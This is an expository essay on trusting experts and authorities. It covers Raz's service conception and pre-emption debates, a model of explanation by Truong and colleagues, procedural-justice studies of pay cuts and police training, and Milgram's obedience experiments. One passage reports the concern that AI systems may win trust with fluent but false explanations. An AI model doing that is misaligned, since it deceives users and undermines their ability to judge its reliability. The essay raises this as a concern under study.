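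This answers the worry that checking experts always requires further trust, because the novice can see some of the results for herself. She can then extend her confidence to people whom proven experts have trained or recommended. The method works best where results come quickly and are easy to see. A gallbladder patient sees only one operation, and if she feels better, she might have recovered anyway. To judge the surgeon, she needs figures on many patients, including how ill they were beforehand, and someone has to compile those figures honestly. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses, and he calls his overall conclusion mixed.

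### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

A novice who has found a good expert must decide whether to treat his word as one piece of evidence or to let it settle the matter. An influential answer comes from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should let someone else decide what they do. His theory, the service conception of authority, has three theses.

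- *Dependence*: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- *Normal justification*: an authority is legitimate for someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgement.
- *Pre-emption*: its directive replaces her own judgement about what to do, and is not just one more reason to weigh against the rest.

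Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator. He should base his decision on their property deeds and their needs, not on what would suit him (dependence). They have reason to obey him if his ruling is likely to be fairer than anything they would work out themselves (normal justification). If he rules that the fence should move, they should stop arguing about the deeds and move it (pre-emption). If each of them obeyed only after deciding that the ruling was correct, they would still have to settle the dispute themselves.

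None of this requires the arbitrator to explain his ruling. He has to act on the right reasons, but the neighbours don't have to know them. They only need some way of telling that he is a good arbitrator. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's theory for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This requirement brings back Goldman's problem, because people who need an authority's help are often badly placed to assess it. In his later article *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many found his account too thin, and he modified parts of it while defending the rest.

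Linda Zagzebski extends the theory from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski holds that a person should let an authority's belief replace her own reasons on a question if she judges conscientiously that this is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own careful reflection. The person still knows her old reasons but no longer weighs them against what the authority says, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

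The main argument for pre-emption, first given by Raz, is about accuracy. Suppose a patient and her doctor each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her health. He gets 90 right, she gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. On average they will disagree about 34 questions, and he will be right about 27 of those. If she always adopts his answer, she scores 90. If she gives his view some weight but sticks to her own in half of the disagreements, picked at random, her score falls to 80. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people tend to guess green on 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

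The argument is less convincing when the answer is a number. In the earlier coin jar example, the best weight for the more accurate adviser's guess was 0.8. The judge would do worse by adopting his guess outright, because her own less accurate guess contains some information that his does not.

Defenders of pre-emption can reply that a layperson's opinion usually contains no such information. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she also gains reason to think that the belief comes from a better assessment of her own evidence. For example, a patient's reading of her scan adds nothing once the surgeon has read the same scan. If she counted both readings, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and her own reading of it is less reliable.

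This reply works for evidence that the patient and the surgeon both have, but it does not cover what only the patient knows, such as that she reacted badly to an anaesthetic as a child. An explanation is useful here even if she can't follow all of it, because she may notice that the surgeon left something out.

### Noticing when an authority has gone wrong

Lackey thinks pre-emption is always a mistake. In her main example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a lifetime of evidence against this. But if his word replaces her own reasons, that evidence no longer counts, and she can rationally believe him.

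Zagzebski anticipates the problem with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient will trust her own belief that nobody should take so many pills more than her judgement that the doctor is a good guide. The doctor then stops being an authority for her, so his advice no longer pre-empts her own reasons.

Lackey asks how the patient could find the prescription outrageous. It is absurd only in light of other things she knows about pills and bodies, and under pre-emption she may not weigh that evidence against what the doctor says. Lackey also points out that members of an insular group may never find their leader's claims outrageous, because the group has shaped everything they would compare those claims with. By Zagzebski's standard, even white supremacists could then be rational to defer to one another.

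She challenges the accuracy argument too. Someone who counted her own reasons but always gave the authority's word more weight would score as well as someone who discarded her reasons. A person can also do better than always following the authority if she makes an exception when she knows that he is wrong. Suppose that in the 100-question example the patient overrules her doctor only 5 times, when she is surest of herself, and is right in 4 of them. The patient then scores 93, against the doctor's 90. This depends on her confidence being a good guide. If she is right in only 1 of the 5, she scores 87, which is worse than if she had always deferred.

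Later defenders of pre-emption have narrowed it. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that laypeople facing expert testimony should not use their own *domain-specific* reasons, meaning reasons that belong to the expert's subject, but may use other knowledge. A patient can reject the 4,000 pills without any medical reasoning, because she can calculate that she would have to swallow more than one every second. But if the doctor prescribes 40 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 4, any doubts she has about the dose are probably medical, and she is supposed to set them aside. Grundmann's view therefore lets laypeople reject some outrageous expert judgements but not all of them. Hexsel defends another restricted version, on which disagreeing with an authority is rational only in a limited range of cases.

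The narrower view answers part of Lackey's objection, since it explains how someone who defers can still notice that an authority is badly wrong. It helps less with errors that only someone with the expert's knowledge could detect. A partial remedy is to raise a doubt without acting on it. The patient can say that her last prescription was for 4 milligrams and let the doctor decide whether that matters. She is still deferring to him, as Hardwig's layperson does when she raises an objection and lets the experts settle it, but he now has a chance to catch the mistake.

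The remedy fails if the doctor is dishonest. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the problem of experts who prey on the people who defer to them. A doctor who abuses a patient may tell her that he is treating her. If she has set aside her own sense that something is wrong, she has little reason left to doubt him, and if she asks for an explanation, he will just lie again. Hexsel argues that the restricted version of pre-emption does not leave people defenseless against such experts. That seems right when the patient has evidence about the doctor's motives, which Hardwig also lets her use, but a careful predator will try to hide that evidence from her.

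Another argument for pre-emption holds that trusting someone means becoming vulnerable to him, so a person who trusts an authority must stop using her own reasons, even as a backup. Jäger rejects this argument in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*. It would be more persuasive if all trust were the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes. But a patient who has her own reason to expect surgery to work is just as vulnerable during the operation as one who has only the surgeon's word.

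Lackey proposes that people should treat every expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh. Jurors already do this when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. Explanations matter much more on this view, because an adviser is supposed to help people understand the question and can't just tell them to take his word for it. In one of her cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and knows the diagnosis only because a competent colleague mentioned it in passing. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist should not assert it flatly, since she couldn't answer any questions about it.

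Jäger makes a related proposal in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). He criticises the demand that people replace their reasons, which he calls "Hobbesian", and prefers a Socratic model in which an authority helps them reassess the reasons they already have.

Lackey also claims that her model makes experts easier to identify. A patient who can't tell which of two hospital ethics consultants is more often right may still be able to tell which one explains things clearly, listens and keeps an open mind. These qualities make a consultant more useful to talk to, and families who feel bullied may ignore good advice. But this claim is the weakest part of the proposal, because these qualities help the patient find the truth only if consultants who have them are also more often right, and Lackey gives no evidence that they are. She does say that someone wholly unreliable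 is no expert, however well he explains, but the patient may not be able to tell who is unreliable.

### Explaining as a search for common ground

An adviser who is willing to explain may still run out of time. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even between honest, rational people who want it to succeed. They treat explaining as a search for something the listener already knows.

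One of their examples is a doctor who wants to know how a diagnostic program works. The program uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. A good way for the engineer to start explaining this would be to compare it to seeking second opinions, which the doctor already understands. But the engineer doesn't think of this and starts with the mathematics, and the consultation ends before they find the connection.

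In the model, the explainer has a network of N concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and K of the others are concepts that the listener has too. At each step she tries one of her concepts to see whether the listener has it. When she finds one, she can lead the listener from it to the new idea, and the explanation succeeds. If K is at least 1, the expected number of steps is

N / (K + 1).

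The formula follows from counting the failures. With N = 100 and K = 9, there are 99 concepts to try, of which 90 are useless. In a random order, the 9 useful concepts divide the useless ones into 10 groups averaging 9 each, so the explainer fails 9 times on average before she succeeds, which makes 10 steps. With K = 1, the 98 useless concepts form two groups averaging 49, so she needs 50 steps on average. The first few shared concepts make the most difference. Going from 1 to 4 saves 30 steps on average, while going from 9 to 19 saves only 5. For a fixed K, a larger N makes the search longer, so an expert who knows more may be harder to learn from.

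The two parties may reasonably stop before they succeed, because each try takes time and neither knows K. They should go on as long as the benefit of success, multiplied by the chance that the next try succeeds, exceeds the cost of the try. Failures lower that chance, because they suggest that the two have little in common. Suppose they begin by thinking every value of K from 0 to 99 equally likely. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. If success is worth £50 to them and each try costs £11, they give up after three failures, because the fourth try is worth only £10. If they in fact share 9 concepts, there is a 75% chance that they will fail three times and give up.

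People may keep trying if they are confident about K. If they knew that K was exactly 9, each failure would slightly raise the chance that the next try succeeds, from 9 in 99 to 9 in 98 and so on, because the useful concepts would still be among those left. Truong and colleagues ran simulations with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the parties were fairly sure of the overlap, the expected benefit of another try rose for a while before it fell. When they were less sure, it fell from the start. The stopping rule is based only on the next try, so it can make people stop too early when they are fairly sure of the overlap, because a try that isn't worth the effort by itself may lead to later ones that are.

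Truong and colleagues describe their conditions as close to ideal. Every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, so she never reaches a dead end, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Nobody lies, misunderstands or has knowledge they can't put into words. All of these problems occur in real explanations. Hardwig's layperson, for example, might find a concept she shares with a physicist and still be unable to follow him from there to relativity.

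In one respect, though, the model makes explanation harder than it is, because the explainer searches without any clue about which concepts the listener has. A good teacher asks what the student has already studied, and a surgeon can assume that his patient knows what a blocked pipe is. A single well-chosen question could replace dozens of steps. The model is also purely theoretical, and nobody has measured N or K for a real surgeon and patient, so it can't show how often explanations fail for this reason.

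It also does not show that trust is inevitable, despite the paper's title. A patient who stops listening to an explanation may trust the surgeon, but she may also rely on him without trusting him, refuse the operation or ask another surgeon. A failed search also gives her no reason to think him trustworthy. Truong and colleagues recognise this danger in AI systems, which may win trust with fluent but false explanations, and recommend that developers build verifiable track records.

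They also argue that someone who accepts a claim on trust can't easily adapt it, apply it to a new case or explain it to anyone else, because she hasn't connected it with what she already knows. But someone who accepts only what others can explain to her will never learn anything too far from what she already knows. A patient told to avoid grapefruit with her new tablets can follow the advice without an explanation, though she won't know whether it also applies to oranges.

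## Explanations and respectful treatment from authorities

Judges, employers and police officers often make decisions that people dislike but cannot refuse. Some people accept these decisions, while others appeal, resign or take revenge. Researchers attribute part of the difference to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reached a decision and treated the people involved.

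### Having a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker started this line of research with a 1975 book on how people react to legal procedures. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies, describes the two kinds of control they distinguished. Suppose a tenant and her landlord disagree about her deposit. She has decision control to the extent that she can influence the outcome, for example if a mediator needs her consent to a settlement. She has process control if she can choose how to present her case and has enough time to do so. Thibaut and Walker found that people were willing to give up decision control as long as they kept process control. Other researchers have repeated this result so often that it has a name, the voice effect.

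People want to be heard partly out of self-interest, since a tenant who can show the judge photographs of her spotless flat is more likely to get her deposit back. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and judge it by how the group's authorities treat them. A judge who hears the tenant out treats her as a member of the community whose word counts. If he cuts her off, she may feel like a nuisance even if he rules in her favour.

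In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students worked toward a target set by the experimenter. Some could give their views before he set it, some only afterward, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to change the target still thought the procedure was fairer than students with no say did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. Being heard therefore seems to make a procedure feel fairer even when it gives people no control over the decision, and having some control seems to make it feel fairer still.

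Onlookers also seem to see unfair treatment as a form of exclusion. Kyprianides and Bradford (2025), in *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, had 300 people read about two police officers responding to a mugging victim's call. When the officers treated him unfairly, readers thought the encounter excluded and distressed him more, and they trusted the police less. This fits Lind and Tyler's account. But the fair and unfair officers differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether readers minded a lack of reasons or a lack of courtesy.

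### Reasons as information and as a sign of respect

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what makes a procedure seem fair. An authority should apply the same rules to everyone, have no stake in the result, use accurate information, have a way to correct mistakes, respect ethical standards and consider the views of everyone affected. The tenant can see hardly any of this. She doesn't know how the judge treated the last ten tenants, or whether he read her file.

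An explanation can help people judge whether a decision was fair. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, note that employees often know little about how their managers reach decisions, so what managers tell them may be their main or only basis for judging fairness. Giving an explanation also shows respect. A judge in a deposit dispute who takes ten minutes to explain to a tenant why the photographs did not persuade him treats her as someone he owes an answer, and she can notice this even if she can't follow the law on deposits.

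Robert Bies and Joseph Moag named this side of fairness interactional justice in 1986. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) divide it into whether the authority explains its reasons clearly and adequately, and whether it treats people with dignity and respect. The organisational psychologist Jerald Greenberg later proposed treating these two parts as separate forms of justice. Informational justice is adequate and truthful explanation, and interpersonal justice is respect and courtesy. Colquitt and colleagues expect courtesy mainly to help people feel better about a bad outcome, and reasons mainly to help them judge the procedure behind it.

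Many researchers have measured explanations and respectful treatment with a single questionnaire scale, often together with voice and Leventhal's criteria. Colquitt and colleagues point out that such a scale can't show how much each element contributes. Separate questions help only a little, because people infer one quality from the other. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that a thorough explanation makes a speaker seem sincere, while regret and eye contact make the explanation seem adequate. The two ratings are closely related in surveys. To find out which of them matters, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other.

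### Pay cuts and theft

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), the best-known study of explanations at work, studies an American manufacturer that lost two large contracts and cut wages by 15% for ten weeks in two of its plants. Greenberg randomly chose which of those two plants would get a full explanation. A third plant, whose products the lost contracts did not affect, kept its normal pay.

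In the first plant, the company president met with staff for about 90 minutes. He said the cut would make layoffs unnecessary and apply to everyone, including him. He showed charts of the company's cash flow to explain why the trouble was temporary, and spent about an hour answering questions, expressing regret each time. In the second plant, a vice president took about 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts, announced the cut, and thanked the staff for bearing with the company, but did not apologise. He offered to answer one or two questions before he left to catch a plane.

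Greenberg then followed the company's weekly figures for missing stock. Staff from headquarters counted tools and supplies outside working hours and calculated the percentage that sales, waste and normal use did not account for. These staff did not know what he expected to find. He also asked employees every two weeks how fair they thought their pay was, and combined their answers into a score from 20 to 90.

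| | Full explanation | Brief explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stock during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Fairness of pay, before the cut | 61 | 57 | 61 |
| Fairness of pay, during the cut | 60 | 40 | 61 |

The three plants had similar rates of missing stock before and after the pay cut. During the cut, the plant with the brief explanation lost 5.2 percentage points more than the plant with normal pay, and the plant with the full explanation lost 2 points more. Theft therefore rose about 60% less at the plant with the full explanation. The 12 workers who resigned were almost a quarter of the second plant's workforce.

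These differences are large, but each condition had only one plant. Greenberg had ten weekly readings from each plant, but readings from the same plant are not independent. Workers in the second plant may have been more tolerant of theft all along, as Greenberg acknowledges, or less ready to believe that the cut would end on time. The similar figures before the cut make this less likely, though such a difference might not show until people felt cheated.

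The speeches also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the information. Greenberg lists the quality of the information, the speaker's sincerity, and the speaker's rank. When he showed videotapes of the two meetings to 112 students, virtually all agreed that the president had given more information and shown more remorse. This confirmed that the meetings differed as he had planned, but also that information and remorse varied together. Some of the information may have worked by removing fear. Only the president said that there would be no layoffs, and a worker who expects to lose his job has more reason to look for another one.

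Missing stock measures resentment more than trust, though workers who believed the president's explanation had less reason to resent the pay cut. They could not audit his charts, and the company would not let Greenberg publish them. But anyone could check the president's promise that the cut would last ten weeks, and the company kept it. That gave workers the kind of track record that Goldman recommends novices look for. It came too late to explain the lower rate of theft during the cut, when workers could judge only by the president's word and manner.

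### Changing the reasons and the manner separately

In a 1993 laboratory experiment, *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg varied the quality of an explanation separately from the concern shown by the person giving it. Students did a clerical task for a promised sum, and some later learned that they would get less. The explanation they heard gave either good or poor information about the reason, and the speaker showed them either a lot of concern or very little. Greenberg tested all four combinations. The students then had a chance to take more money than they were due.

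According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, explanations worked better when they were thorough and when the speaker was sensitive. The two effects were additive, so a thorough explanation helped about as much when it came from a cold speaker as from a caring one. Greenberg reported the same pattern in a 1994 study of how employees reacted to a smoking ban at work.

This is better evidence than the study of the plants that reasons matter as more than a polite gesture, because the content of the explanation made a difference even when the speaker was equally caring. It is also evidence that manner matters in its own right, since the same information worked better when it was given with concern.

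The separation is not perfect, because a caring manner usually conveys some information. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that experimenters often include expressions of remorse in it. A manager who says he is sorry admits that he has harmed someone, which tells the employee something about how he sees the decision. Because the apology may be evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, a manager also has a reason to fake it.

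Debra Shapiro and colleagues varied similar features in 1994 and found that both specific content and a sensitive manner made people rate an explanation as more adequate. The features had more influence when people heard the explanation than when they read it. The researchers had expected this, because listeners also pick up tone and other cues to sincerity.

Skarlicki, Folger and Gee found in 2004 that a polite message or an apology with no substance made a bad outcome seem more unfair than no message did, and led people to suspect manipulation. This seems to conflict with the idea that the two effects simply add up, which implies that courtesy should help even without reasons. But the results may be compatible, because Greenberg compared a caring explanation with an uncaring one, while Skarlicki and colleagues compared polite words with silence. A rejected job applicant might prefer a kind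 letter to a curt one and still resent any letter that gives no reason.

Reasons can backfire as well. Bobocel and Farrell found in 1996 that a poor excuse for a company's diversity policy made observers think the policy less fair than if they had heard no explanation. People seem to take a bad reason as a sign that the organisation has no good one, or does not think them worth the trouble. Either way they are judging what they hear, which is hard to square with the idea that anything in the form of a reason will satisfy them. (Experiments on reasons without content belong to the research on persuasion.)

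### Excuses, justifications and apologies

The president's speech used most of the ways people account for a bad decision. Blaming the cut on the lost contracts was an excuse, which admits that something bad has happened but denies responsibility for it. Saying that the alternative was layoffs was a justification, which accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right or less bad than it looks. His regret resembled an apology, which accepts both the harm and the blame. The vice president offered little more than the excuse.

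Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To Justify or Excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples to measure how much explanations from authorities help, looking at both whether an explanation was given and whether it was adequate. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they then cooperated, retaliated (by stealing or complaining, for example) or withdrew (by resigning or staying away from work). Excuses had stronger effects than justifications.

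Shaw and colleagues had predicted this from Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano's fairness theory, which holds that people blame an authority for a bad outcome if they think that they *would* have been better off if it had acted differently, that it *could* have done so, and that it *should* have. A believable excuse persuades people that the authority could not have acted differently. If the contracts are gone and there is no money, the president could not have kept wages up, so there is no point in asking whether he should have. When he gives a justification instead, he admits that he had a choice and defends the one he made. That leaves more to argue about, since a worker may agree that the cut saved jobs and still think that the shareholders should have paid for it.

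Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, as expected, since people rarely question outcomes that favour them. They also helped more when the decision affected people's material interests, their relationships with the authority or their moral principles. A pay cut can affect all three, because it lowers employees' income, may show them that the company thinks little of them, and may break a promise.

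The advantage of excuses does not hold everywhere. In a 1996 study of how companies answered customer complaints, Donald Conlon and Noel Murray found that customers reacted better to apologies and justifications than to excuses, and better still to an apology and a justification together. They reasoned that people who write to complain have already decided who is to blame, so an excuse only contradicts them. Excuses can also weaken the authority of the person who makes them. When Bobocel and colleagues asked people to imagine that a manager had turned down their request, participants liked him more if he blamed someone else but thought him a weaker leader.

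A more serious worry about these effects is that researchers outside the laboratory usually find out whether an explanation was adequate by asking the people who received it, and people are more likely to think an explanation adequate if they already trust the speaker. Denise Rousseau and Snehal Tijoriwala found this in 1999 when they surveyed nurses at a hospital that was reorganising their work. Nurses were more likely to believe the management's reasons for the change if they trusted the management, or if their colleagues believed those reasons. Some of the link between good explanations and favourable attitudes must therefore exist because trust makes people more likely to accept explanations, as Karen Jones's account of trust as optimism would predict.

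Distrust can make an explanation less effective. Martin Davidson and Raymond Friedman described a hypothetical manager who treated a Black employee unfairly, and then gave an excuse for the treatment. The excuse did not reduce Black respondents' sense of injustice. The researchers attributed this partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice. Such a reaction can be reasonable, because someone who has heard many false excuses has evidence about how often excuses are true.

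Experiments on excuses mostly measure whether people accept them, not whether they are true. A manager who had a choice gains a lot by denying it, and most employees cannot tell whether he had one. Organisational researchers have sensibly warned managers since the 1980s not to use explanations to cover up deception, but their results also show why a manager might be tempted to.

### Training the police to be fair

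Field trials with the police test more directly whether an authority can earn more trust by changing how it behaves. In 2013 Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues published the results of a trial in Queensland, Australia, where the police stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. They randomly assigned 60 of these operations to two groups. In one, officers worked as usual, and in the other, they followed a script in which they told drivers that the police had picked them at random, explained why the tests mattered, asked for their views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script rated the encounter as fairer and thought better of the police in general. Only about one driver in eight returned the questionnaire, so it is uncertain how the rest felt.

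In a study published in 2015, Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach with roadside vehicle checks in Scotland and got the opposite result. Drivers who met officers in the experimental group were less satisfied and trusted those officers less than drivers who met officers working as usual. The response rate was even lower than in Queensland. When MacQueen and Bradford looked into what had gone wrong, they found that managers had communicated the aims of the trial poorly and that some officers resented it. Drivers who hear friendly words from a resentful officer may react like the people in Skarlicki's experiment who suspected manipulation.

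These trials are part of a wider dispute over whether fair policing changes people's attitudes and behaviour. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that most of the evidence is correlational. In surveys, people who think the police are fair also tend to accept police authority as legitimate and say they obey the law. But people who already respect the police may see whatever an officer does as fair, or upbringing or neighbourhood may shape both attitudes. Nagin and Telep found little evidence that police forces could make people more law-abiding by treating them better. Tyler replied the same year, in *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?*, that experiments and studies over time, including some in courts and workplaces, support a causal effect, and that the critics had dismissed the theory too soon.

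Tyler's reply is partly convincing about attitudes, since Greenberg and others changed people's reactions by changing how someone treated them. But a student who has lost a few dollars is in a very different situation from a resident of a high-crime street, and the dispute is mainly about whether fair treatment works on such streets.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers paired 28 patrol officers by background and randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training in listening to people, treating them with respect, and showing neutrality and trustworthy motives. The other officers had half a day of training on ordinary police tactics. The researchers also randomly assigned half of the streets to each group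 of officers for nine months in each city.

The training changed how officers behaved. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers averaged 27.8 on an overall score for fair treatment, compared with 23.8 for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.39 standard deviations, between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and moderate (0.5). Trained officers were also disrespectful less often, by about 0.5 standard deviations. They made over 60% fewer arrests, though this compares only 14 trained officers with 14 others.

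Residents noticed some of this. Interviewers asked them for their views before and after the nine months. On a four-point scale, agreement that the police harassed or mistreated people fell by 0.06 on the streets with trained officers and rose by 0.08 on the others. Agreement that the police used too much force fell by 0.11 on the streets with trained officers and hardly changed on the others. The result for harassment is stronger. Weisburd and colleagues tested only for changes in the direction they expected. Under the more usual test, which allows for changes in either direction, the result for force would narrowly miss statistical significance.

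But when interviewers asked directly whether the police treated people fairly, or whether the police were legitimate, the answers did not differ between the two groups of streets. According to the theory behind the training, fair conduct makes people see the police as fair, which makes the police seem legitimate, which makes people obey the law. Here the conduct improved, but the next two steps did not follow. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the theory as a whole.

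The researchers suggest that the residents may have seen too little of the trained officers. Other officers still answered emergency calls, and the trained ones supplied only about half of the police time on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about 60% in Houston. The choice of interviewees may also matter, since the Queensland researchers surveyed drivers who had just spoken to an officer, while the American interviewers spoke to residents whether or not they had ever dealt with one. The pandemic also forced the researchers to do the final Houston survey by telephone, and only 109 people took part, but the overall pattern was similar without Houston.

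Recorded crime fell slightly on the streets with trained officers. Both groups of streets had about 3.1 recorded incidents a month before the trial, but during it the streets with trained officers had about 2.9 and the others 3.4. The estimated relative reduction, from a statistical model, was 14%. One possible reason is that officers who make fewer arrests write fewer reports. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. But calls from the public, which don't depend on officers' reports, showed a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, and so did recorded incidents in the six months after the trial. If crime did fall, it probably wasn't because fair treatment made the police seem more legitimate, since residents' views of police legitimacy had not changed.

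The Queensland script and the American training both combined explanation with respect. Officers in Queensland gave reasons and thanked drivers in the same short speech, and the American officers learned both in a single course. Observers scored different kinds of conduct separately, but those scores measure what officers did, not what residents responded to. The largest change was a drop in disrespect, and Weisburd and colleagues cite earlier findings that disrespectful encounters influence people's views of the police particularly strongly. Residents may therefore have reported less harassment because officers insulted fewer people, whether or not the officers explained themselves better.

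## Power, dependence and obedience

Drivers pull over for rude police officers as well as polite ones because either can arrest them, so drivers' obedience is poor evidence that they trust the police. But some psychologists think that depending on a powerful person can itself lead people to trust him, even if he explains nothing.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's own way in a social relationship, even against resistance. He defined authority more narrowly, as the chance that a given group of people will obey a command. He thought stable authority usually depends on legitimacy, the belief that whoever gives the commands has a right to do so. People may believe this because the person holds office under the law, as a judge does, because custom gives them the position, as with a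 hereditary chief, or because followers are devoted to them as an exceptional person, as with a prophet. Fair treatment can also strengthen the belief. Weber's term describes what people think, so a government whose citizens accept its right to rule, but would act better on their own judgement, can be legitimate in his sense but not in Raz's.

In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five things that give one person power over another, and Raven later added a sixth, information. Suppose a senior doctor wants a junior colleague to stay late with a patient.

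- *Reward*: he can write her a good reference.
- *Coercion*: he can give her the worst shifts if she refuses.
- *Legitimacy*: she accepts that his position gives him the right to ask.
- *Expertise*: she thinks he knows which patients need watching.
- *Identification*: she admires him and wants to be like him.
- *Information*: he shows her the blood results, and she can see for herself that the patient is getting worse.

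Reward, coercion and legitimacy can all make her stay even if she thinks he is careless and unkind. She still needs to believe that he will keep his side of the bargain, since a threat is pointless if she expects the bad shifts anyway, but she may be relying on the hospital to hold him to it. If he gives her information that she can check herself, she hardly needs to trust him. But his expertise influences her only if she believes that he has the skill and is telling the truth. People usually trust those they admire, though they sometimes imitate a brilliant colleague they would never confide in.

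*Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers* proposes that coercion makes people less inclined to trust a tax office automatically, even when the office coerces only others, because heavy enforcement suggests that many people are cheating.

### Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram carried out the best-known experiments on obedience between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University. His volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. Each played a teacher who had to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, the teacher could hear the learner screaming in the next room, while an experimenter stayed with the teacher and told him to go on.

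*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants. Some versions changed the authority's presence, rank or institution. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts, about 500 times the rate that psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the procedure. (Many accounts give 65%, or 26 of 40, which was the result of several similar versions.) Across all 21 versions, the rate was 43.6%.

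| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline, experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions and goes | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter goes and puts another "participant" in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Another "participant" suggests the shocks without authority | 4 of 20 (20%) |
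| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner mentions heart trouble, at Yale | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Same, at Yale with different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Same, in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Far fewer men gave the strongest shock when the experimenter left the room. Milgram reported that some told the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage when they were giving the weakest shock. French and Raven thought that compliance with threats lasts only while the powerful person can see what people do, so they would have expected this result if the men had been complying under pressure.

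Rank also mattered. More people followed the other "participant", who was an actor, when the experimenter had put him in charge than when he only made suggestions. The evidence that Yale's prestige made people obey is weaker. Psychologists often cite the lower obedience rate in Bridgeport, but the rate at Yale itself fell almost as far when Milgram changed the actors. *Meta-Milgram* found eight factors that reliably affected obedience, including the experimenter's distance, his legitimacy and whether he told people to increase the shocks, but not the setting. When people could choose the voltage themselves, hardly anyone went to the maximum, so it is unlikely that they simply enjoyed hurting the learner.

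### Orders and appeals to science

If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter went through four set prods in order until the teacher went on. The first three were "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue" and "It is absolutely essential that you continue". Only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order.

The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in the 2000s, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He and his colleagues later found that the first prod persuaded 64% of people to carry on, the second 46% and the third 10%, while nobody obeyed the fourth. Some of Milgram's participants had reacted in the same way, including one who answered that he did have a choice and was not going ahead. People were still willing to give shocks in a more recent experiment, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being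 solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), where 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed every switch up to 150 volts.

In Burger's study, only people who had already resisted three prods heard the order, and they may have been the most determined to stop, so his figures do not show that it failed because it was an order. In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided this problem by giving each participant a single prod, repeated after every picture. They asked 100 volunteers online to choose an insulting word from a list for each of 30 pictures of groups. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan, but the groups became steadily more pleasant, and the last was a family walking in a park. After each picture, participants could click one button to continue or another to stop.

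| Prod (25 people each) | Average number of pictures reached | Reached all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% |
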